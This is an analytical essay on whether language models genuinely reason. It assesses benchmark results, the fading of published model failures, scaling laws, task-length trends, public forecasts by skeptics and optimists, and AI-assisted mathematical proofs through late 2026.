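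On the same day, he predicted that o3 might score under 30 percent on the next version, ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person would score over 95 percent. The version of o3 that OpenAI released scored about 3 percent. It used much less computation than the preview, so the comparison is imperfect. The result is still hard for an optimist to explain, because a model that solves three quarters of one set of puzzles through general ability should solve more than 3 percent of a similar set that people can also solve.

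In February 2026, two months after GPT-5.2 passed 50 percent on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent. In March, Chollet's foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on small video games without instructions and compares how many actions they need with how many a person needs. The leading models at the time scored under 1 percent.

These low launch scores are weak evidence for either side. The designers look for tasks that people find easy and current models find hard, so a new version will start with low scores whichever side is right. How fast scores rise afterwards is more informative. Models took five years to reach high scores on ARC-AGI-1 and about one year on ARC-AGI-2. A skeptic can answer that developers now target each version as soon as it appears and can generate millions of practice puzzles. That explanation predicts a large drop in scores every time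 the format changes, and so far it has been right. But if optimists are right about general ability, the drop should be getting smaller.

In a study from the Santa Fe Institute, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues tested whether models solve such puzzles for the right reasons. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same style, each built around one idea such as "inside" or "above", and asked models for the rule as well as the answer. When the grids were in text form, the best models gave about as many correct answers as people did. But their stated rules relied more often than people's did on what the researchers called "surface-level 'shortcuts'", features that happened to fit the examples, rather than on the intended idea. When the grids were images, models often stated a good rule but failed to apply it, so accuracy alone would have underrated them.

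Skeptics had reason to predict these shortcuts, which few optimists would have predicted. The study's weak point is the assumption that a model used the rule it stated, which is doubtful for chains of thought in general. The study also relied on a judge to decide which rules were intended, and a rule that gives correct answers in an unexpected way isn't always worse.

### How long do the findings last?

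Most of these experiments used models that are now old. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, asked how many published findings still hold. The two Stanford researchers took 50 widely cited claims about language models and repeated the tests on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim they compared the size of the effect in recent models with its original size:

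e = effect now / effect in the original paper.

An e of 1 means the effect is as strong as ever, and 0 means it has disappeared. They fitted a trend line to the models' e values by release date and read off its value for 30 September 2026. If that value was 0.2 or less, they called the claim expired.

Of the 50 claims, 22 had expired by this measure, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger. Five of the nine claims about reasoning had expired. The expired findings include models' trouble with arithmetic in other bases, the example from Wu and colleagues, and with counting the letters in a word. The reversal curse and difficulty with questions that require joining two facts have only weakened. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, written for the Russian magazine TechInsider, that the findings came from papers from late 2022 to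 late 2025, and that those that expired lasted about 16 months on average.

The threshold of one fifth is reasonable but arbitrary, and it is relative to the size of the original effect. GPT-4's gap between probable and improbable ciphers was 38 points, so that finding would count as expired with a gap of 7 points remaining. A finding whose gap shrank from 10 points to 3 would count only as weakened, though a 3-point gap matters less to anyone using the model. The trend line also mixes small models with large ones. Queen and Zou note that a claim can expire while the effect is still strong in some models. Presumably a claim can also count as persisting because small models still show an effect that the best ones have lost. With only nine claims about reasoning, the difference between five expired and four could easily be luck.

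Repeating the original test has two further drawbacks. The test questions and discussions of the right answers have been on the internet for years, so some findings may have expired because models trained on the answers. A test that has become too easy also can't show an effect that remains. On the original questions, o1-preview did no better at common tasks than at rare ones, but it did do better at common tasks when the questions were harder. Finding out how many of the effects had really gone would require harder versions of all 22 expired tests. However, some of the effects may have been smaller than reported from the start, because researchers tend to cite the most striking results, and the first report of a striking result is often an overestimate.

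Still, the study is a reason not to treat an old failure as a fact about language models in general. Journals make this mistake easy because they publish tests of old models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that those from 2026 had tested models with a median age of 531 days, or about 17 months. That is longer than the 16 months an expired finding lasted on average. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) cites an April 2026 article that tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and reported that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain exam questions.

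In *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) compared the best models of December 2023 with those of August 2024 on logic puzzles and concluded that progress had stalled. But the December version of GPT-4 had already scored 99 percent with one kind of prompt, which left little room to improve. They also found, correctly, that nearly all the recent gains came from getting models to write out their steps. Their comparison was badly timed, because in September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to write out its steps.

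### What does the fading count against?

The riskiest predictions were that irrelevant clauses would mislead the models, that renaming the terms in a planning problem would make their plans fail, and that they would decode probable sentences better than improbable ones. All three came true, when many optimists expected otherwise. By Lakatos's standard, the pattern-matcher programme was progressive in 2023 and 2024, at least in this branch, and anyone who relied on it would have better predicted where GPT-4 would fail. The drop in accuracy when a problem's numbers change and the collapse on long puzzles are weaker evidence, since a fallible reasoner would show them too.

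Whether the later fading hurts the programme depends on what its members concluded from the failures. McCoy and colleagues claimed that the statistics of text shape a model's errors. If so, better decoding should shrink those errors on easy material and leave them on hard material, which is what happened with o1-preview. So far the fading has made the theory matter less often in practice, but it has given no reason to think the theory false. If testers made ciphers steadily harder for a model of late 2026 and its errors never followed the probability of the answer, the theory would have failed for that model. Queen and Zou found that three effects had strengthened, including the tendency of models asked for random numbers to favour some over others. This fits a system that samples from learned habits, although people are also bad at choosing random numbers.

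Mirzadeh and Kambhampati drew larger conclusions. *GSM-Symbolic* suggests that the models of 2024 "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning", and Kambhampati's group held that language models cannot plan. If an inability follows from what a language model is, it should not shrink by half with one change of training method, so here the fading does count against the theory. A skeptic can repair the theory by saying that reasoning models improve only where a program can check the answers during training, as Kambhampati now says of mathematics and code. Unlike "it must have been in the training data", this repair implies something beyond the results it was made to explain, namely that failures should fade quickly on tasks with checkable answers and slowly on the rest.

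Queen and Zou's results give it some support, because the findings that expired were mostly failures of capability, such as miscounting letters, and those that persisted mostly concerned preferences and judgment. But seven of the ten findings about models as judges and reviewers had also expired or weakened, even though answers are much harder to check in that kind of work. An optimist would add that a tendency to flatter the user is not a failure to reason. A sharper test would use new problems that people find equally difficult, half from fields where developers can check answers automatically and half from fields where only experts can, and track how the next few generations of models do on each half.

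## How have the public forecasts of both sides fared?

Skeptics and optimists have both made many public forecasts about machine reasoning. Forecasters have less control than experimenters, who choose the task, the models and when to stop, because a forecast's result arrives later and its original wording stays online.

### Which forecasts should count?

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, logs the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked one as correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 mathematical olympiad. Optimists made most of these predictions, but the low success rate may partly reflect how the website selects them, since loud forecasts are usually extreme. Suppose a thousand people guess next year's score on some test, and their guesses scatter evenly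 around the right answer. If a website logs only the ten highest guesses, all ten will be too high, even though the group as a whole had no bias.

*2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection from the forum LessWrong, found that most forecasts about 2025 overestimated progress. It also warned of a selection effect, because people who make striking forecasts about the near future tend to expect striking things to happen. Selection skews the skeptics' record in the opposite direction, since critics mostly quote a prediction that AI will "never" do something after a model has done it.

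Under a fairer rule, a forecast counts only if its maker published it before the result, if it concerns what models can do rather than profits or laws, and if it gives a date, names a model or says "never". If someone published a list, every item counts, including the dull ones. A single famous forecast can still show how its maker dealt with being wrong, but nobody can calculate a success rate from such cases. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a skeptic, holds himself to a stricter standard. He promised to track his dated predictions every year for 32 years, and has done so for eight.

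### The skeptics' record

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022), Marcus wrote that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He thought larger models were starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In one of his examples, a thirsty person has poured a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story with "drink it. You are now dead."

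Optimists expected larger models to keep improving at reasoning, and for the next few years they were right. A month after the essay, Google announced PaLM, which was about three times the size of GPT-3. Using a chain of thought, it solved about 58 percent of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, more than any smaller version of PaLM. GPT-4 followed a year later. Because the essay's forecast included the word "perhaps", these results don't refute it outright, but it would have been a poor basis for planning in 2022.

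Marcus later told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that his essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. He did argue that, but he also wrote that the trouble had already begun. At the end of 2024 he counted his warning as confirmed, because people in the industry were saying that size alone no longer brought the same gains. He had a point, since developers were by then turning to reasoning training, but GPT-4 had come out between the essay and that claim.

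Marcus's seven predictions about GPT-4 are easier to score, because they concern a named model and he published them on Christmas Day 2022, less than three months before its release. In *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, Marcus (2022) said that it would make baffling mistakes, reason unreliably, invent facts fluently, fall short of general intelligence and leave the problem of alignment unsolved. All five predictions were correct. His sixth, that developers would not be able to connect its output reliably to other programs, fared worse. Within months OpenAI had given developers a way to let GPT-4 call their software, and they built many products on it, though not flawless ones. His last prediction, that the field would shift towards systems with built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning, still has until the 2030s to come true.

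Few optimists had claimed that GPT-4 would be infallible or generally intelligent, so most of these hits took little risk. The one about invented facts took more. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the company Inflection AI, predicted that such "hallucinations" would be largely gone by 2025. They were not, and Marcus deserves the credit. (The headline in TechInsider on Queen and Zou's study was that models no longer invent references, so part of the problem may now be fading.)

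Marcus reused the list for the next model. In *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, he disclosed that he had "searched-and-replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5". The reuse shows that the forecast was worded too vaguely to measure progress between the two models, since "common" errors could mean one invented fact in five or one in fifty.

Marcus (2023) was bolder about arithmetic. In *Math is hard*, he discussed MathGLM, a model with two billion weights that its developers had trained on 50 million arithmetic problems. It got 85 percent of five-digit multiplications right, while OpenAI's models got under 7 percent, but it did worse as the numbers got longer. Marcus concluded that language models generalize by similarity to what they have seen and "never, ever" arrive at a complete and reliable procedure. An optimist would have expected better training to produce such a procedure.

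In May 2024 Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 a sixteenth the size of MathGLM to write out every step of a multiplication, then gradually removed the steps from its training text. The model could then multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy without writing out any steps. This is strong evidence against the view that such networks can't get far beyond the easy cases. It doesn't refute all of Marcus's claim, because it doesn't show that the network had learned a procedure for numbers of any length.

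Marcus's yearly lists of forecasts have done well by his own count. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he scored himself at 16 out of 17 on his high-confidence forecasts for 2025. Those forecasts, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, include several about profits, lawsuits and electricity. In nine of the 17, he predicted that something would "continue", and predictions of no change are usually right over a single year. But he was also right against two rivals who had predicted large changes for 2025. Musk expected AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce. Marcus has also admitted misses, including that he was "flat out wrong about investors". For 2026 he predicted no AGI and no useful household robots, and guessed that his forecasts would do less well than usual because researchers were trying more new ideas. His list did not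 include a forecast that models would settle famous mathematical problems, which they did that year.

In a January 2022 interview, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would "never" learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it, because no text explains this. Within about a year, models were answering such questions correctly. His own example soon became useless as a test because developers could train on the online interview, but models also correctly answered versions with other objects.

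In talks in 2023, LeCun argued that if each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of 10,000 tokens will almost never be right. He thought this couldn't be fixed without a major redesign. It was a risky prediction, and it failed. Reasoning models use the same kind of network, and writing thousands of tokens before they answer makes them more accurate. His argument depended on models being unable to correct earlier errors. LeCun still holds that text alone can't teach a model enough about the physical world, and in late 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds a different kind of system. If that system succeeds where language models fail, it will be better evidence for his view than his earlier arguments.

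### Scaling laws

The optimists' most exact prediction is an equation. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the average penalty per token on new text, the −log p that training tries to reduce, falls as a power of the computation C used in training:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05.

Here C₀ is a constant. Using ten times the computation multiplies the penalty by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of 11 percent. Marcus objected in Nautilus that such laws are "mere observations that might not hold forever". He is right, and the equation also implies steeply diminishing returns, since halving the penalty takes 2^20, or about a million, times the computation.

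Part of the original advice was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any extra computation on a larger network. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran more careful experiments and fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of the text itself. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula predicts a loss of 1.99. About the same computation could train a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, for a predicted loss of 1.94. DeepMind trained this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. By Lakatos's standard, this repair was progressive because it led to a new prediction that was then confirmed.

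OpenAI then forecast GPT-4's final penalty shortly after training began, using only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and later reported that the forecast was accurate. The prediction is hard to fault, but it is weak evidence about reasoning, because skeptics also expect a larger pattern matcher with more data to predict text better. The equation would favour optimists only if the penalty were linked to the ability to solve problems.

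In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", tasks on which small models scored near zero and large ones suddenly did well, a jump that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models. Some optimists took this as a reason to expect further surprises. But no result could contradict that expectation until someone names the ability and the model size at which it should appear.

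Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of the suddenness came from how the tests were scored. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability p. If the scorer accepts only a perfect answer, the score is p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score jumps from 3 percent to 33 percent to 77 percent. They predicted that the jumps would disappear if testers gave credit for partly correct answers, and confirmed this for GPT-3's arithmetic. They also produced artificial "emergence" in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict metric.

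Their reply removes much of the mystery, but the large model can still do something that the small one can't when judged on fully correct answers, which are what a person doing sums needs. Optimists can also use the reply to forecast, by measuring p in small models and working out when p⁵ will become useful.

### The length of tasks

In March 2025, METR forecast that the length of software task an agent completes half the time would double about every seven months. This forecast has been too cautious. The best model at the time managed tasks that take a person about an hour, and seven-month doublings would have brought that to about 6 hours over the next 18 months. Faisal (2026), crediting The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now manages tasks of about a work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A 40-hour work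 week is more than six times the forecast length. Skeptics who expected diminishing returns should have expected a result below METR's forecast.

The measurement is rough. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR estimated that errors in the human times might justify cutting the lengths for the best models by about 30 percent, but it could not rule out any figure from zero to 60 percent. A 60 percent cut would still leave 16 hours.

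Statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and METR's trend exaggerated progress while models were crossing the lower range, mostly in 2023 and 2024. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises with task length roughly as METR had assumed.

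In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues at METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR had models design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Skeptics such as Kambhampati, who attribute recent gains to training on checkable answers, had more reason to expect these results than an optimist who thinks reasoning is one general ability.

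### Dates

Musk has repeatedly moved the dates in his AI forecasts. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, recount that he said in 2022 that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. During 2025 he said that superintelligence might come that year, and otherwise "next year for sure". On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complains that Musk moved the date quietly and ignored two offers of a million-dollar bet. Only the 2029 date has not moved. The series is degenerating because nothing in the later forecasts explains why the earlier ones failed.

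Other optimists have also been wrong. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks that forecast as false "in the relevant sense". The deadline is near for Anthropic's forecast that AI systems will match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027.

In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 2025. None did. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. McLau scored 0.36, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50 percent. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) notes that a mathematician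 working with Claude settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, on 20 November 2026. McLau was therefore wrong about the year and the company, but someone who expected the problems to remain unsolved for decades would have scored better on his question despite being further from the truth.

The mathematician Daniel Litt underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, at three-to-one odds, that within five years AI would not be producing number theory papers fit for a leading journal for $100,000 or less each. He conceded less than a year and a half later, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* (2026).

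Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has made the most instructive set of forecasts, because she attached probabilities and scored the whole list. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she first reviewed her forecasts for 2025, where she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. In January 2026 she named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones at about 20 percent. She scored them in August, with some help from two AI models whose verdicts she sometimes overruled:

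| Area | 80 percent task | By August 2026 | 20 percent task | By August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's party for 20 | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent 4-minute film | Close | Make a 10-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
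| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a ten-hour game as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

If her probabilities were right, AI should manage about four of the first five tasks and one of the second five by December. With more than four months left, it had managed roughly three of the first five and one of the second. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected. She also pointed out that she had chosen easily specified tasks, which favours AI. The journal paper is ambiguous because several people told her that the agents could do the mathematics but could not explain it well enough.

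Cotra's numerical forecasts were too cautious. She expected a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and Epoch AI reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. She also expected METR's longest measured task to be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast far too low and guessed over 100 hours. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she revised her forecast on thin evidence. METR has since measured a task length of one work week, which is between her two forecasts.

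The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, came with a rough median of 2028 for an AI that could do all the coding of a leading company's best engineer. Later that year, forecaster Eli Lifland put his median for such a system at May 2031 and for a superhuman AI researcher at March 2032. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected one in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They consider this milestone reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones.

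Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They took this to mean AI multiplies the rate by about 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November.

Unlike Musk, the group moved its dates before the deadlines had passed, named the evidence, and admitted that its model had not predicted it. One would expect honest forecasters to move their dates both later and earlier. But the dates swung by four or five years within a single year, so none of them deserved much confidence when the group published it, and the latest relies heavily on one METR report that has many redactions. It will at least be easy to tell by the end of 2027 whether anything like the group's superhuman researcher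 exists, provided that any company that has one discloses it.

### Did the repairs predict anything new?

Until about 2024, many optimists expected larger base models to bring most of the gains in reasoning. When those gains slowed, they looked to reasoning training instead. This change had been partly predicted. In June 2024, three months before OpenAI released o1, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that letting models think at length would bring a large jump in ability. With o1, OpenAI published graphs in which accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily as it multiplied the computation used for reinforcement learning or for thinking before answering.

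This implied that training and thinking for longer would make models much better at tasks where a program can check the answers, and it did. About a week after Cotra made her forecasts for 2025, OpenAI announced that o3 had raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, from about 2 percent to about 24 percent. So the repair was progressive for mathematics and code. Optimists also expect the gains to spread to work that nobody can check automatically, but METR's results on judgment offer little support for that so far. If the gap is still as wide in two years, optimists will need another repair.

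Skeptics' claims have often shifted from "models cannot" to "models cannot reliably". This is a large concession from a skeptic who had said that models can't plan or will never learn some fact, but not from one who had already specified reliability, as Marcus did in 2022 when he challenged Musk with a test that required a system to "reliably construct bug-free code". Whether the newer claim predicts anything depends on what "reliably" means.

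METR's figures offer a way to fix the meaning. Besides the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, which in early 2025 was about a quarter as long for the best model. A simple curve with this property is

p / (1 − p) = H / t,

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and H is the length for 50 percent. If H is 40 hours, the agent should succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of 10 hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. (Fithian's results suggest that the curve is least accurate for tasks as short as that.) A skeptic can fairly call this unreliable. But if the curve keeps its shape and H doubles every 3.6 months, a task that agents now complete half the time will reach 80 percent in about 7 months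 and 99 percent in about two years.

"Cannot reliably" therefore predicts something new only if skeptics expect the high-reliability lengths to fall further behind. There are signs that this happened in 2026. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* discusses how the 50 percent length had begun to grow faster than the 80 percent length after years in which they moved together. It also mentions the suspicion that noise is responsible, and METR's own analysis suggests that errors in the human times raise the 50 percent length for the best models and lower the 80 percent length. Marcus's forecast that agents would remain unreliable through 2025 came true, so the skeptics' repair has had some success, but less than the optimists' repair, mainly because few skeptics have said what failure rate they expect.

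### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which they wrote together, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel that both men accept will decide whether each task is feasible with about a million dollars of computation and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried it. The AI can be tailored somewhat to each task, but it can't be ten separate systems.

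At these stakes, Brundage needs about a 91 percent chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000) to break even. If the tasks were equally hard and independent, he would need about an 89 percent chance on each. Marcus could sensibly accept the bet while thinking he would probably lose, and the two men warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning.

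In 2022 Marcus had offered Musk an easier test, in which AI had to do three of five tasks by 2029. Four of those tasks reappear in the later bet, and the fifth, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, needs a robot. The Metaculus page that showed Marcus as the favourite in the new bet also showed a 96 percent chance that AI would do more than two of his earlier tasks before 2030. So the new list is much harder, but Marcus can't fairly be accused of moving the goalposts, because his opponent in the new bet agreed to it.

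In September 2026 Marcus put the number of tasks that AI had solved at "approximately zero". That seems too low if the question is what is feasible. The panel has not ruled on any of them, so the right-hand column below is an estimate:

| Task | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its jokes, plot twists and motives | Plausible, but unproven for a whole film |
| 2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably feasible |
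| 3. Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing anything | Close, but a single invented fact could fail it |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Partly done; Claude Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, but agents do poorly at Slay the Spire |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably feasible if a program checks every citation |
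| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Agents can write far more than that, but not without bugs |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human help | Not done |
| 8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays with little or no human help | Not done |
| 9. Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable, because of the mathematical results of 2026 |
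| 10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Probably close |

The two men later clarified that, to pass the tenth task, the AI should succeed on 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics. In November, *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, carried the headline that AI's ability to do this kind of translation "is changing math", which is a looser standard than 20 out of 20. For the sixth task, Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, which turns programs into machine instructions, though she adds that they did not do it perfectly. Human programmers seldom write 10,000 lines without a bug either, so much will depend on how strictly the panel reads the task's wording.

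Brundage can lose at most two of the ten tasks and still win. Even if AI manages the other seven, it must also produce a prize-worthy book, a prize-worthy screenplay or a discovery of Nobel quality. The discovery now looks the most likely of the three, which few people would have guessed in 2024. If the panel decides that the mathematics of 2026 had too much human help, or that it is not science in the required sense, Brundage will need AI to produce the book or the screenplay instead.

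## What do the mathematical results of 2026 show about reasoning?

Brundage's chance of winning his bet may depend on the mathematical results of 2026. These results are also less exposed to contamination than test scores, because a model that settles an open problem can't have copied the answer from its training data unless someone had already solved it without the experts noticing.

### What the models proved

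In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows hardly faster than n, so that for every ε > 0 it stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+ε) such pairs. According to Quanta Magazine, a general-purpose reasoning model did this in one shot. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) adds that the company was evaluating the model at the time. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

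On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share of full solutions at 63 percent, with special cases solved in another 27 percent. OpenAI said that almost all of the results came from a single agent and a single prompt (reported in Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026).

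For 42 percent of the problems, the release included a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program, the kernel, checks every step of a Lean proof against a few axioms. A proof that passes is correct, but someone still has to check that the theorem it proves matches the original problem. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the October proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such corrections normal at the frontier of mathematics.

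One of the October papers proved, with a Lean proof, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously proved such a bound for any number below 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that the zeros with real parts between 0 and 1 all have real part 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. If none has a real part above θ, the number of primes below x differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^θ. For x = 10^16, the new result limits the error to about 10^14, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10^8. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this result, and Leech and colleagues infer that the model needed far more computation.

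A proof of the full hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude, along with a proof of a generalization to related functions. Alpöge chose the approach, by analogy with a simpler setting, and directed the work. He says Claude then went further than he could, in parts of number theory that he doesn't know well. He released the proof only in Lean, at about 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes compiling all 175,187 files, confirming that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and running a second, independently written kernel, with no errors. On 25 November Luke Sernau, other Anthropic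 staff and Claude posted a version with about 76,000 lines, which passed six kernels.

Two more results came in early December. Every complex matrix of size two or more maps some smaller space, such as a line, into itself. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether the same is true of every bounded linear operator on a separable Hilbert space, which is roughly the infinite-dimensional version of the question. An internal Anthropic model built a counterexample, in a five-page paper signed by Claude. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that the company's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed proof checkers. An internal OpenAI model then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar,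 December 2026) reports that the model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and that the main result has a Lean proof. It is not yet clear how much people steered either model.

Binder ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them, then counted the solutions:

| Rank | Solved 1975–2025 | Solved since May 2026 |
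|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 |

The 32 recent solutions in the top hundred came within six months and outnumber all those from 1992 to 2025. In the top 300, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of what people solved over the last decade. This counts against the suspicion of some mathematicians that models were mainly good at finding counterexamples.

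Scores on benchmark problems rose just as fast. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, was about 5 percent when that level launched in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent on a revised version. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems, so the results on open problems are better evidence.

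### How much did people contribute?

Marcus wrote on 22 November that AI "could not have done it on its own". The work did take more than a prompt to "Solve Riemann", and Alpöge deserves a large share of the credit. But that doesn't settle whether Claude reasoned, because a doctoral student may still do most of the reasoning when a supervisor picks the problem and suggests an approach.

The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who studied the model's solution to the unit distance problem would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking for one. That makes the result less remarkable as mathematics, but the experts would have had to reason to find the counterexample.

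Anyone who thinks models need expert guidance should not expect them to settle hard problems from a bare statement. The October results seem to contradict this, since OpenAI attributes almost all of them to a single prompt. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the 372, and outsiders can't tell whether the others contained hints. A controlled comparison could give a model fifty open problems as bare statements, and fifty of similar rank with a page of suggestions from an expert. If guidance matters as much as Marcus thinks, the model should solve several times as many of the second fifty as of the first. He could make that a novel prediction by naming the ratio before the test.

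### Did a search program do the work?

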